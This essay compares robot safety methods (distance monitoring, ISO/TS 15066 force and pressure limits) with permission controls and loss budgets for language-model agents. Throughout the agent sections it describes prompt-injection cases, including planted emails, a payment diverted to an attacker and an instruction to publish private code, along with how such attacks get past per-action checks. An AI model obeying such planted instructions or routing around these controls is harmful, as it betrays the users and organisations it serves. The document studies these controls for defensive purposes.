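Bajrami and colleagues compare the 9% productivity gain in their factory study with the reduction of up to 26.5% in task time that Scalera and colleagues achieved over an older method with changing zones. The 26.5% figure matches a single example run, in which the time fell from 18.19 to 13.37 seconds. The average reduction over all 100 simulations was about 8%. Productivity and task time are different measures, but the factory result compares better with this average than with the 26.5% figure.

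The camera's output was only advice to a safety engineer, partly because the camera and its software were not safety-rated. The existing laser scanner still stopped the robot. The protective field also has to pass an acceptance test before the cell can use it, so it cannot change from minute to minute. Bajrami and colleagues expect that changing the field automatically during operation would be much harder, because the perception system would have to meet the reliability requirements for safety equipment.

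Companies were reluctant to accept even advice, and a 9% gain was apparently not enough to persuade them. Any change would require a new risk assessment, and they also worried about data protection. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German firms that install robot systems, in which 66% of respondents said that safety-related data would help them assess risks, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use such data to reassess a cell already in operation.

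They conclude that the method would work best before a cell goes into service, when there is no approved design to reopen. However, the method needs recordings of people around a working cell, and they found that foot traffic differed noticeably between similar cells. A company would therefore have to record people at the planned site before the robot is installed, and people may move differently once it is there.

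### A learned component that proposes but does not enforce

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, instead let a neural network control a robot's speed directly. Their two-armed robot inserted and soldered cables in 108 electric motors over about five hours, without a fence. The network used laser measurements to estimate which parts of the surrounding space were occupied. The robot slowed to 70% of normal speed when something entered a strip 0.3 to 0.6 m wide around its working area, and stopped when something entered the working area itself.

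To compare how much production time different rules would add, Kim and colleagues replayed recordings made with workers present. Compared with a robot that never slowed down, the network's rule added 9%. A rule that stopped the robot whenever the scanner detected anything within 0.2 m of the table added 23%. Zones that changed with the arm's speed added 11%, so these more elaborate zones did not improve on the network's rule in this cell.

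With the network's rule, the cell would therefore produce about 13% more in the same time than with the simple stopping rule. That is not far from the 9% that Bajrami and colleagues gained from advice alone, although the cells and starting points were different. A factory might be able to get much of the benefit of learned perception without letting it control the robot.

The replay measured lost time, but not how often the network missed a person. Kim and colleagues trained the network on simulations in which moving boxes stood in for people. It at first detected obstacles that were not there, so they added less than eight minutes of real recordings with nobody present and labelled all the space in them as empty. The training data therefore included no real people, and the real recordings only trained the network when not to react. It may still detect people well, but a factory would need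 evidence of that before relying on it. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

The Fraunhofer method needs much less evidence about its camera because every candidate field already satisfies the separation formula at the speed permitted for that field. The recordings only help choose among these fields. If someone walks into an area that was empty during the recordings, the robot still has room to stop. A learned component can therefore safely propose a limit if something else checks the proposal against a rule that does not depend on the component being right.

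### What an agent's recorded activity could justify

The same division is possible for language-model agents. Suppose a company logs every tool call that its issue-summarising agent makes for a month, and the agent only reads issues. A program could propose replacing the agent's broad token with one that only permits reading issues. After a person approves the change, the code-hosting service enforces it. The program could be a language model, as long as it cannot issue the token.

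Logs showing that an agent does not use a permission are good evidence for removing it. If the removal is a mistake, the agent will usually fail at some task and someone will notice. Some permissions are exceptions because they matter only in emergencies. An agent may go a month without restoring a backup and then urgently need to.

A company could also replay the logged calls against several sets of rules and count how often each set would have required the user's approval, much like counting the stops that each protective field would have caused. The replay is less reliable for software because an agent that meets a refusal may try something else, whereas a passer-by's route probably depends little on whether the robot stops. The log therefore doesn't show what the agent would have done after the first refusal. The company could find out by running the agent on a disposable copy of its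 files.

Logs are much weaker evidence for adding a permission or removing an approval step. Suppose an agent has sent 500 emails with a person's approval, and none of them caused harm. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the rate of harmful emails could still be as high as 3 in 500. Even that estimate assumes that future emails resemble past ones and that the approver did not stop any harmful ones. The first assumption fails if an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, and logs from a month without an attack are weak evidence of how the agent would respond to one.

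The log may also contain the results of an earlier attack. If the agent has already followed planted instructions to copy files to an outside address, a program that learns from the log could classify this access as necessary. Bajrami and colleagues had a similar problem separating workers at the cell from passers-by, but the passers-by were not trying to be mistaken for workers.

Software also makes permissions easy to change. Factories hesitate to alter a protective field because they have to repeat the risk assessment, but a user can choose "always allow" in a second. The agent then has lasting permission, although the user has judged only the first case.

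To use logs as the Fraunhofer study used its recordings, a company would first need several sets of permissions that are all acceptable even if the agent behaves badly. For example, one set could limit emails to the company's own staff, and another could hold them for ten minutes so that someone can cancel them. The company could then use the logs to choose the set that interrupts people least. It would have to decide separately whether an email to the wrong colleague is acceptable, because the logs cannot show that.

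## Limiting the harm of contact, and the loss from a single action

Separation monitoring tries to prevent a moving robot from touching anyone, while power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure. The second method suits jobs where a person works right beside the robot, and it does not need sensors that track people because an engineer can cap the robot's speed in advance.

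Software has similar limits, such as a maximum payment. They cap the loss from a single mistake but don't prevent an agent from making one.

### Bumping and clamping

In a transient contact, the robot bumps a part of the body that is free to move away. In a clamping contact, which the standards call quasi-static, it presses the body part against something fixed, such as a table. People tolerate a brief force better than a lasting one, so ISO/TS 15066 allows twice as much force in the first half second. The limit for the back of the hand is 280 newtons (N) at first and then 140 N (about the weight of 14 kg), according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). The standard doesn't allow this increase for the face and skull.

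For each body region, a robot has to stay within one limit on total force and another on peak pressure, which is the highest force per unit of area at any point of contact. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the pressure limit deals with edges and corners. The force limit matters more for padded surfaces, which can overload deeper tissue without much pressure on the skin.

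### The pain study behind the limits

The pressure limits come from a study that researchers at the University of Mainz finished in 2014. They tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers, at 29 points from the forehead to the calf. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the researchers held each person still and pressed a blunt plunger, 14 mm square, against the skin. The force rose by 2 to 5 N per second until the person pushed a button to signal that they had begun to feel pain.

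DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports that pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the tip of the weaker hand's index finger, the median threshold was 185 N/cm², but a tenth of people felt pain by 84 N/cm² and another tenth not until 341 N/cm² or more. DGUV set the limit for that fingertip at 270 N/cm², the level that three-quarters of the thresholds fell below, so most of the subjects would have felt some pain at the limit. But pain begins well before injury, and the researchers saw only 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV cautions that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

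The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV took them from a review of 180 publications, and the doubling for brief contact also comes from older literature. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, says nobody had verified the existing limits on human subjects. That seems right for the force limits but not for the pressure limits. Its researchers have since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a plunger and proposed new limits. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the 2025 edition of the main robot standard still keeps the old limits. For *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed objects of different sizes against people to help develop a dummy that could replace human subjects in collision tests.

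### From a force limit to a speed limit

An engineer needs to convert the force limit into a speed limit that the robot's controller can enforce. ISO/TS 15066 does this by treating the robot and the body part as two masses joined by a spring, which represents soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues set out the steps of the conversion.

A robot of mass m_R moves at speed v and hits a body part of mass m_H that is standing still. The spring compresses until both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is v × m_R / (m_R + m_H). By then the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where:

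μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

That energy is now in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, so setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Both masses are effective masses, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision. For the robot, the standard uses half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the mass of its load. For a person, it uses 0.6 kg for a hand but 75 kg for a thigh, because someone who is standing cannot pull a leg away. A clamped body part cannot move, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy one, and μ equals m_R.

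The table applies the formula to the Franka Panda, a light robot arm. Zanella and colleagues put its effective mass at 5.545 kg without a tool. The body values come from the specification, as reproduced by Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*.

| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit, clamped | 140 N | 140 N |
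| Force limit, free to move | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Effective mass | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Speed limit, free to move | 1.39 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| Speed limit, clamped | 0.22 m/s | 0.38 m/s |

The hand and the chest have the same force limits, but the robot may hit a free hand at a much higher speed because the hand is light and moves aside before the force builds up. A hand trapped against a table cannot move aside, so the speed limit for hitting it drops by more than 80%. This is lower than the limit for the chest, whose softer tissue gives way further.

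The standard's method accounts for only part of this drop. Zanella and colleagues point out that, for clamping, the method lowers the permitted force but still uses the mass of a hand that is free to move. It therefore permits a speed of 0.69 m/s, about three times what is safe for a clamped hand. Testers can catch the error by measuring the force, since DGUV requires them to fix the force-measuring device in place.

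Zanella and colleagues also calculated limits for the same arm in many positions. The limits averaged 2.21 m/s for a free hand and 1.55 m/s for a free chest. With clamping, they averaged about 0.57 m/s for the hand and 0.76 m/s for the chest, so the chest again has the higher limit only when clamped. Their limits are higher partly because the arm's effective mass is usually below the standard's estimate. But even with the standard's mass, their limit for a free hand is about 1.99 m/s, which corresponds to a force of about 400 N, so they seem to have allowed more force than 280 N.

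### Sharp, hot and heavy objects

These speeds are valid only for blunt contact. The pressure limit for the back of the weaker hand is 190 N/cm² when the hand is clamped. An edge that touches only 0.1 cm² of skin reaches that pressure at 19 N, so the clamped speed limit falls from 0.22 to 0.03 m/s. A blade is worse because it cuts tissue instead of compressing it, so the formula's spring model no longer describes the injury. The Mainz study used a rounded plunger and has no data on cuts. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked at a 2016 safety conference whether a force-limited robot with a knife is an acceptable collaborative application.

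A limit on kinetic energy doesn't account for temperature. Kim and colleagues calculated that the right arm of their cable-soldering robot carried at most 0.295 joules of kinetic energy in the zone where it slows down, below the limit of 0.49 joules for a person's hand. A bump at that energy should be tolerable, but the calculation doesn't cover burns from a hot soldering tool or workpiece.

The formula also covers heavy objects, but it gives a lower speed limit for them. If the Panda carried 3 kg, its limit for hitting a chest that is free to move would fall from 0.80 to 0.67 m/s. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of operation. It also wants engineers to lay out the cell so that the robot cannot reach anyone's head. If the robot can reach someone's head and cannot tell which part of the body it might hit, the engineer has to assume the face. Zanella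 and colleagues calculate that the Panda could then move at only 0.10 to 0.15 m/s.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Lucci and colleagues combined force limiting with separation monitoring. Under their rule, the robot only has to slow to a safe contact speed by the time it reaches the person:

v ≤ d / T + F_max / √(k × m_R)

The combined rule adds the simple separation limit, which is the distance d divided by the stopping time T, to the speed limit for clamped contact. In the paper's example, a robot with an effective mass of 14 kg and a stopping time of 0.5 seconds is near someone's upper arm, for which the force limit is 150 N and the stiffness is 30 N/mm. These values give a contact speed limit of 0.23 m/s. At a distance of 25 cm, separation monitoring alone would allow 0.50 m/s, and the combined rule allows 0.73 m/s. At the point of contact, separation monitoring requires the robot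 to be at a standstill, while the combined rule allows 0.23 m/s.

They tested the rule on a two-armed ABB YuMi robot, with a camera that tracked a person working opposite it. On average, the robot approached the person 20% faster than with separation monitoring alone and 460% faster than with force limiting alone. The YuMi meets the real contact limits even at full speed, so they cut the limits to a tenth so that they would slow the robot. This exaggerates the gain over force limiting, which would have been much faster with the real limits. It probably understates the gain over separation monitoring, because the real limits would have allowed faster contact. The test measured approach speed, not the time taken to finish a job.

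The rule does not fully account for people's movement. The contact limit applies to the relative speed of robot and person, but the test assumed the person was still or moving slowly. Someone walking into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s exceeds the Panda's limit for a free hand. Lucci and colleagues say their method could allow for human movement by enlarging the space the person is assumed to occupy. They also exclude robots with sharp edges or heavy loads.

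A 2025 system uses the same idea but sets different limits for different parts of the body. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller had a robot tighten three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. They measured the force and pressure of test collisions and set speed limits of 5 cm/s near the head, 10 cm/s near the hands and chest, and 20 cm/s near the thighs. The robot took 35.1 seconds when it always moved at the lowest safe speed, 27.0 seconds with an ordinary laser scanner, and 22.8 seconds with a camera that recognised body parts. The scanner therefore achieved about two-thirds of the camera's reduction in time.

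The recognition software was also slow. Up to 0.81 seconds passed before the robot had reduced its speed, and a walking person would cover 1.3 m in that time. Bricher and Müller tested one person on one task and do not present the system as certified or ready for use.

### Caps on one action and on the total

A cap on loss is the closest software equivalent of a force limit. A payment service can refuse any transfer above $500, and a database can refuse a command that would change more than 100 rows. A mail server can limit an agent to 20 messages an hour. If the service enforces these caps, text planted in something the agent reads cannot raise them.

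The analogy works best for money and volume, which a program can count before it carries out an action. Restricting recipients, for example with a mail server that delivers only within the company, mainly rules out the most dangerous targets rather than limiting the amount of harm. A good cell layout similarly keeps the robot away from people's heads.

A cap on each action does not limit the total effect. An agent that may change 100 rows at a time can change 100,000 rows in 1,000 commands. Robot safety standards have a similar weakness. Zanella and colleagues note that they do not cover repeated or sustained contact, which can strain muscles and joints even if each push is harmless.

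Some robot controllers keep a running total of the energy they use, called a virtual energy tank. The tank starts with a fixed allowance, and the controller's commands draw on it. Zanella and colleagues warn that too large an allowance doesn't constrain the robot in practice, and that a robot can still do harm by releasing the energy too quickly. Some designs therefore limit the rate as well. Software needs limits on both the total and the rate for the same reason.

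A rate limit on each agent is not enough when a company runs many of them. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent has a rate limit and may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate a total loss of $250,000 a day. Then a supplier's price alert gives every agent a reason to buy at once. Every purchase passes its individual checks, but the company's losses exceed its tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, losses are 48 times the tolerance.

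### How the Irreversibility Budget works

Mohammadi proposes a shared record of the losses that would remain after refunds and other recovery. A trusted program outside the agents estimates this loss for each action and reserves that amount before the action runs. It refuses the action if the reservation would exceed the budget of the agent, its workflow, or the whole company. If the action is cancelled, the program releases the reservation.

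In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase on average, but the program allows for a bad case and counts 52% of the price against the daily budget. A typical order of $15,000 uses $7,800 of the budget, which covers 32 such orders. Losses stayed within the tolerance in every run and averaged about 48% of it.

Splitting an order does not help an attacker much, because the charge depends on the amount, not the number of orders. When an attacker divided a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the individual checks let all of it through, while the budget let through $459,000. Reserving money in advance also works better than waiting for losses to appear. With a circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once losses reach the tolerance, losses ended at 2.2 times the tolerance when the breaker's information arrived late.

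The budget also restricts legitimate work. It allowed only 14% of the purchases that the price alert triggered, and once it was used up, later orders had to wait for the next period or for special approval.

The good results depend heavily on correct prices, which Mohammadi derived in the simulation from the same assumptions that generated the losses. When the program charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. A shared cause can also make every loss worse at once. When the event that set off the purchases also cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the account still showed them as within budget.

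Agents with different tasks tend to act alike when they encounter the same planted instruction. In existing test runs that Mohammadi examined, an average of 84% of them took the same outside action. An attack could therefore cause many losses at once, and prices that assume the losses are independent would be too low.

A company that cannot estimate recovery could count every purchase against the budget at its full price, so that spending could never exceed the budget, however little was recovered. Mohammadi argues that a cap of this kind is safe only when it is too conservative to be useful, but in the simulation the more precise pricing allowed only 1.8 times as much spending. It seems reasonable to give up that extra spending for a limit that does not depend on a forecast.

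### Secrets and losses without a common unit

A limit on volume does little to protect a secret, because one short message can disclose a password even under a cap of 20 messages an hour or 100 rows per query. The sharp tool in the robot example is similar, since a small contact does damage that the usual measure doesn't capture. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by whether they need no undoing, can be reversed exactly, can be compensated for at a cost, or cannot be compensated for. Disclosing a secret often belongs in the last group.

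A budget could in principle include the disclosure of a secret, but the estimated loss would have to cover everything the secret gives access to. For an important password, that loss would exceed any sensible budget, so the program would always refuse. Forbidding the agent to send the password achieves the same result without the calculation, and never giving the agent the password is better still.

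Other losses have no agreed unit. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for money, data, availability and legal exposure when nobody can convert one into another, but did not test this. With separate budgets, nobody has to decide how many lost records equal an hour of downtime. Someone still has to decide how much of each loss is acceptable, and counting may not help, because publishing a thousand business addresses may matter less than publishing one medical file.

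Pain, like the harm a language-model agent can cause, has no natural unit. Robot engineers measured it by pressing a plunger against 100 people until they pushed a button to signal pain. The same test worked for everyone because bodies respond to pressure in broadly similar ways. The harm from a disclosed file depends on what it contains and who receives it, so a measurement made at one company may be a poor guide to the harm at another.

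## What could take the place of distance for a software agent

Distance works well as the basis for a robot's speed limit because a sensor can measure it, it changes gradually, and it shrinks before anyone gets hurt. A laser scanner also measures the same distance whatever the robot's own software reports, so the limit does not depend on those reports being true.

No single quantity in software has all four properties. The table compares four partial substitutes with distance.

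| Candidate | Measurable | Gradual | Early warning | Independent of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (robots) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance to the task | Only by judgement | No | One call at a time | If the judge is separate |
| Trust in the agent | No agreed scale | In principle | If it falls as soon as the agent reads hostile text | Partly |
| Exposure to untrusted text and private data | Yes, once labelled | In a few steps | Usually | Yes |
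| Authority already held | Yes, if one program issues it all | In steps | Usually | Yes |

A program can hold a call until a check finishes, so early warning matters mainly when several calls, each harmless by itself, combine to do damage.

### Relevance to the task

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions are authorised. An agent summarising issues has no reason to delete a repository, even if its credential would allow it. The limit therefore has to come from something with information about the task.

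*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype in which a language model writes new rules for every task. Suppose Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The rules let the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They also forbid it to delete email. An ordinary program then checks each action against the rules, so text that misleads the agent cannot change the result of the check. The model that writes the rules receives Alice's request and some information the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses, but not the contents of her emails.

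Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks of their own design. An agent with no rules completed 14.0 of them on average. It completed 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed rule against deletion, and none with a fixed rule against any change, because every task involved writing something. They also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The agent without rules followed these instructions even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails. It was right to allow the forwarding only in that task, but a test with a single planted email is weak evidence that Conseca is secure.

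Keeping the rule-writing model away from emails protects it from planted instructions, but if Alice says "do what my manager's email asks", the model cannot know what to allow. The prototype also trusts file names, which an attacker can sometimes choose, for instance by sending an attachment that Alice saves. Conseca checks actions one at a time, so it would let an agent flood an inbox with emails that are each acceptable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that a misled agent could work out what the rules are likely to allow and reach a harmful goal through permitted steps. It adds that the whole guarantee assumes the rule-writing model is safe.

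### Rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change as the agent gets more information. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes sending the user a summary of recent emails on Slack, a chat service, so the model proposes rules that also allow reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to messages sent to that name. The agent then reads an email containing a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and a deceived model might propose allowing that too.

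A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together, compares each proposed update with the current rules. An update takes effect at once if it allows nothing that the current rules don't already allow. Otherwise, it needs approval. A mistake by the model can therefore remove permissions, but it can't add any unless the approver also makes a mistake. In tests, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

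On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a second set of tasks, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. However, Shi, He and colleagues set the program to approve every request for wider permissions in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee about approval therefore contributed nothing to the results, which depended on the model proposing sensible rules. Slightly fewer attacks succeeded when the program refused every request, and none did when a person reviewed the first set of rules and each request.

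The agent in these tests ran on GPT-4o, an old model that often follows planted instructions. When the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions looked much like legitimate ones, so a human approver might have missed them too.

### Rules written in advance or rules written by a model

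People can inspect a rule written in advance before the agent does anything, and the same call always gets the same answer. But somebody has to foresee every task. A fixed rule that lets an agent send money allows thefts as well as refunds unless it lists every legitimate recipient. A model can write rules for tasks that nobody foresaw, but it may write different rules for the same request on different days, and often nobody reads them before the agent acts.

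Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, try to get the advantages of both. People write one set of rules, and a model answers five multiple-choice questions about each proposed call:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible?
- Is the risk of irreversible harm or disclosure high or low?
- Does the tool serve the goal directly, prepare for it, support it, or not fit it?
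- Does the user's request justify the details of the call, such as the recipient?

There are only 96 possible combinations of answers, so an auditor can look up the verdict for every one. Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, and an attacker, Eve, has planted a note in the transaction list with an instruction to pay Eve instead. Sending money fits Alice's goal, but nothing in her request justifies paying Eve. If the agent tries to pay Eve, the rules block the call and return the reason to the agent, which can then pay Bob.

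Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attacks against agents built on two open-weight models. With Qwen3-235B, 26.5% of the attacks succeeded without protection and none succeeded with MetaPermit. They also gave MetaPermit 95 harmful calls directly, along with text that revealed the rules and instructed the model how to answer. It wrongly rated the risk as low for about 17% of the calls, but still blocked all 95 because of the questions about the tool and the details.

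The protection reduced the share of tasks that the Qwen agent completed under attack from 62% to 50%. The loss was concentrated in open-ended tasks, with completion falling from 69% to 19% for work on GitHub and from 45% to 9% for shopping. In such tasks, the agent often needs instructions contained in text from other people, so it is hard to tell which details the user's request justifies.

The answers were also unstable. Ma and colleagues ran each of 50 calls through the model 20 times with identical inputs. All five answers stayed the same across all 20 runs for only 6% of the calls. Different answers often lead to the same verdict, so the verdict stayed the same for 42% of the calls, compared with 32% when the model gave a verdict directly. On average, 90% of the runs for a call agreed with its most common verdict, but for more than half of the calls, MetaPermit blocked the call in some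 runs and allowed it in others.

Fixed rules therefore make a model's judgement easier to inspect and somewhat steadier, but the limit still depends on that judgement. Relevance also has no gradual scale. An agent that should pay Bob can wrongly pay Eve without first passing through less and less suitable recipients.

### Trust in the agent

A safety rule could also judge the agent's condition instead of its action. In their survey of agent security, Shi and colleagues propose their ratio of trust to risk because fixed permissions do not adjust as an agent's trustworthiness changes. Permissions granted at login suit ordinary programs, whose code fixes what they do afterwards, but an agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read.

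The trust score is the product of scores for the reliability of the agent's sources, the model's confidence, the consistency of its reasoning, the tool, and what the tool is likely to return. The risk score is the highest of three scores, for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the damage could spread.

In one of their examples, an advertisement on a web page contains hidden instructions for an agent to transfer money. Multiplying the source score for web text, 0.1, by the agent's confidence that it has read the words correctly, 0.9, gives 0.09. The transfer is unrelated to what the user was doing, so the intention scores 0.3. With a risk of 1.0, the ratio is 0.09 × 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5.

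Shi and colleagues assigned these numbers by hand, and even a transfer that the user had explicitly requested could not reach the threshold of 1.5. Trust cannot exceed 1, so the ratio for a transfer cannot exceed 1 either. Their other example, a phone agent that taps the screen at inhuman speed to buy tickets, has the same problem. The risk is 0.9, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.11, but the threshold is 1.2. Nobody would notice such an error from the scores alone, whereas an engineer who miscalculated a separation distance could discover the mistake by making the robot stop.

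Some of the scores also depend on the agent. An agent that has accepted a planted instruction may be perfectly confident, and Shi and colleagues warn that attackers must not be able to fake low uncertainty. A text's source is more reliable evidence, because the program around the agent can record where each text came from without relying on the model.

### Exposure to untrusted text and private data

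Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns exposure into a simple count. Until researchers can reliably stop prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The list closely resembles the three ingredients Willison identified in the GitHub attack, but its last item covers any change, not only sending data out.

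The count doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, because a program can check which tools the agent has and which texts it has read. It also gives some warning, since an agent that has read a stranger's message and a private file has not yet leaked anything. But the count moves in whole steps, and the last step may take only a single call. Somebody also has to decide what is untrustworthy or sensitive. The rule is meant to prevent the worst results of prompt injection, so an agent that satisfies it can still delete the wrong files by mistake.

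In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) track exposure in more detail. They first looked at the instruction files developers write for coding agents. In 90% of the projects, these files included rules about order, such as running the tests before committing code. A fixed list of allowed tools cannot express such a rule.

FAVA uses a language model to turn the task and the agent's actions so far into a graph of files, tools and destinations, with links that show where data has gone. A file can carry a label such as "secret", which spreads to whatever the agent makes from it. Only a transformation that the designers trust, such as a redaction tool, can remove a label. Before each action that has an effect, a solver checks the graph against fixed rules, for example that secret data must not reach the network. FAVA blocks the action if the solver finds a violation or if the task looks risky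 or ambiguous.

In 801 test cases, FAVA made the right decision 90.5% of the time and blocked 98.9% of the actions it should have blocked, but it allowed only 57.7% of the harmless ones. A guard that blocked everything would have been right 80% of the time, because that share of the cases were violations. FAVA allowed only 3 of the 72 harmless actions in OpenAgentSafety and OctoBench, the two largest collections, which describe tasks in ordinary language. Blocking everything would have equalled its score on OpenAgentSafety and beaten it on OctoBench. FAVA made no errors in the other 225 cases, but for 190 of those the benchmark supplied the evidence about what the agent had done.

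The solver typically answered in less than a millisecond, and Zhang and colleagues trace the errors to the information it received. In one case, an agent had to format an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and FAVA treated the quotation as new harmful content. In another, the model overlooked a project's rules about tests, so the solver had no rule to enforce. Exposure is easy to count once the labels exist, but if a model assigns them, the count depends on the model's judgement.

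Software can at least respond by degrees, even where the measurement is coarse. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* that an agent should sometimes disclose less instead of refusing. A senior manager who asks for a summary of a financial report would get the figures and client names, while a junior analyst would get a general overview. This is more like slowing a robot down than stopping it. The paper offers no experiments, though, and a summary can still reveal what it was supposed to leave out.

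### Authority already held

It is easier to establish what an agent can do at a given moment than what it intends. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) defines a distance between two actions, based on where their resources sit in a company's hierarchy. Two resources that share only the company as a whole are 0.5 apart. Two in the same department are 0.125 apart, and each further level they share divides the distance by four. Sensitive resources have their distance multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. Here a large distance signals danger, because an agent's influence could reach across the company.

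Anyone with the company's permission records can calculate this distance, and the agent cannot affect the result. But the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero, because both concern the same resource, and Parisel says the measure does not represent severity. The measure depends on permissions assigned beforehand, so it does not change as the agent works. This makes it better suited to reviewing a company's agents than to setting a limit that has to change from moment to moment.

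### How elastic least privilege works

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, combine exposure with authority held, and recalculate both as the agent works. Least privilege is the long-standing principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. In the elastic version, an agent's permissions stretch when a task needs more and then spring back. The proposal has five main parts:

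- The baseline is what the agent may always do, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most it can obtain without a change of policy by its owner.
- The ceiling is a set of forbidden operations and combinations, such as all three Rule of Two properties in one session.
- A lease puts a time limit on each extra permission. In the suggested settings, it lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
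- The budget pays for extra permissions by the minute and refills over time. If it runs out, the agent loses everything above its baseline.

A separate program, the issuer, hands out the credentials and enforces these rules. It also shows the agent how much of its allowance each permission would use and lets it return permissions early, which gives the agent a reason to choose the less powerful of two tools.

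The cost per minute is:

cost rate = s × (sum of h × w over all extra permissions)

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − proximity)

Proximity is the share of the combination's dangerous properties that the session already has. With one property of three, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, and the issuer refuses the request without applying the formula. Since s multiplies the whole sum, a permission that brings the session closer to the ceiling also makes every other extra permission add more to the total.

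In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed charging people tokens for access to secret documents. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with clearance read one document on a screen for a day. Later researchers worried that constantly weighing token charges would burden staff, and that people would use up leftover tokens before they expired. Parkinson and colleagues argue that an agent can compare token charges at every step without getting tired. But an agent has no natural reason to save its tokens, so the issuer has to enforce the limit.

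### A build repair and an attack

Parkinson and colleagues simulate two examples on GitHub, with settings chosen to illustrate the model. They did not test real agents. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The agent's baseline lets it read public issues, which strangers can write, so every session starts with one dangerous property.

In the first example, the agent has to repair a failed software build in a public repository. It could ask for permission to read and write the code straight away. Writing to a public repository counts as communicating with the outside, so the session would have two dangerous properties. It would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 units over a full 20-minute lease.

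Instead, the agent first asks only to read the code, at 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it has found the fault and asks to write as well. The rate rises to 14, slightly more than 12 because this is its second request. Six minutes later it has finished and gives both permissions back, for a total of 93 units. Most of the 147-unit reduction comes from giving the permissions back promptly. If the agent had asked for both at the start and returned them after the same 12 minutes, the total would have been 144 units, so reading first accounts for only 51 of the 147.

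In the second example, the agent is summarising public issues when it reads a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. Each minute, it asks to read another private repository. Private data is the second dangerous property, so the multiplier is 3 from the first request. The cost rate starts at 3.5 units a minute and reaches 49.3 with the eighth repository. Four minutes after the first request, the agent tries to open a pull request on a public repository, which would publish the code. That would add the third property, so the ceiling blocks the pull request.

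A ninth repository would exceed the agent's budget, so the issuer asks the owner to decide. The owner sees a single request that grows to 22 private repositories for an issue summary, and does not approve it. The budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. Fifteen minutes later, the agent tries to publish again. The ceiling still blocks it, because the session keeps a record of the private data the agent has read.

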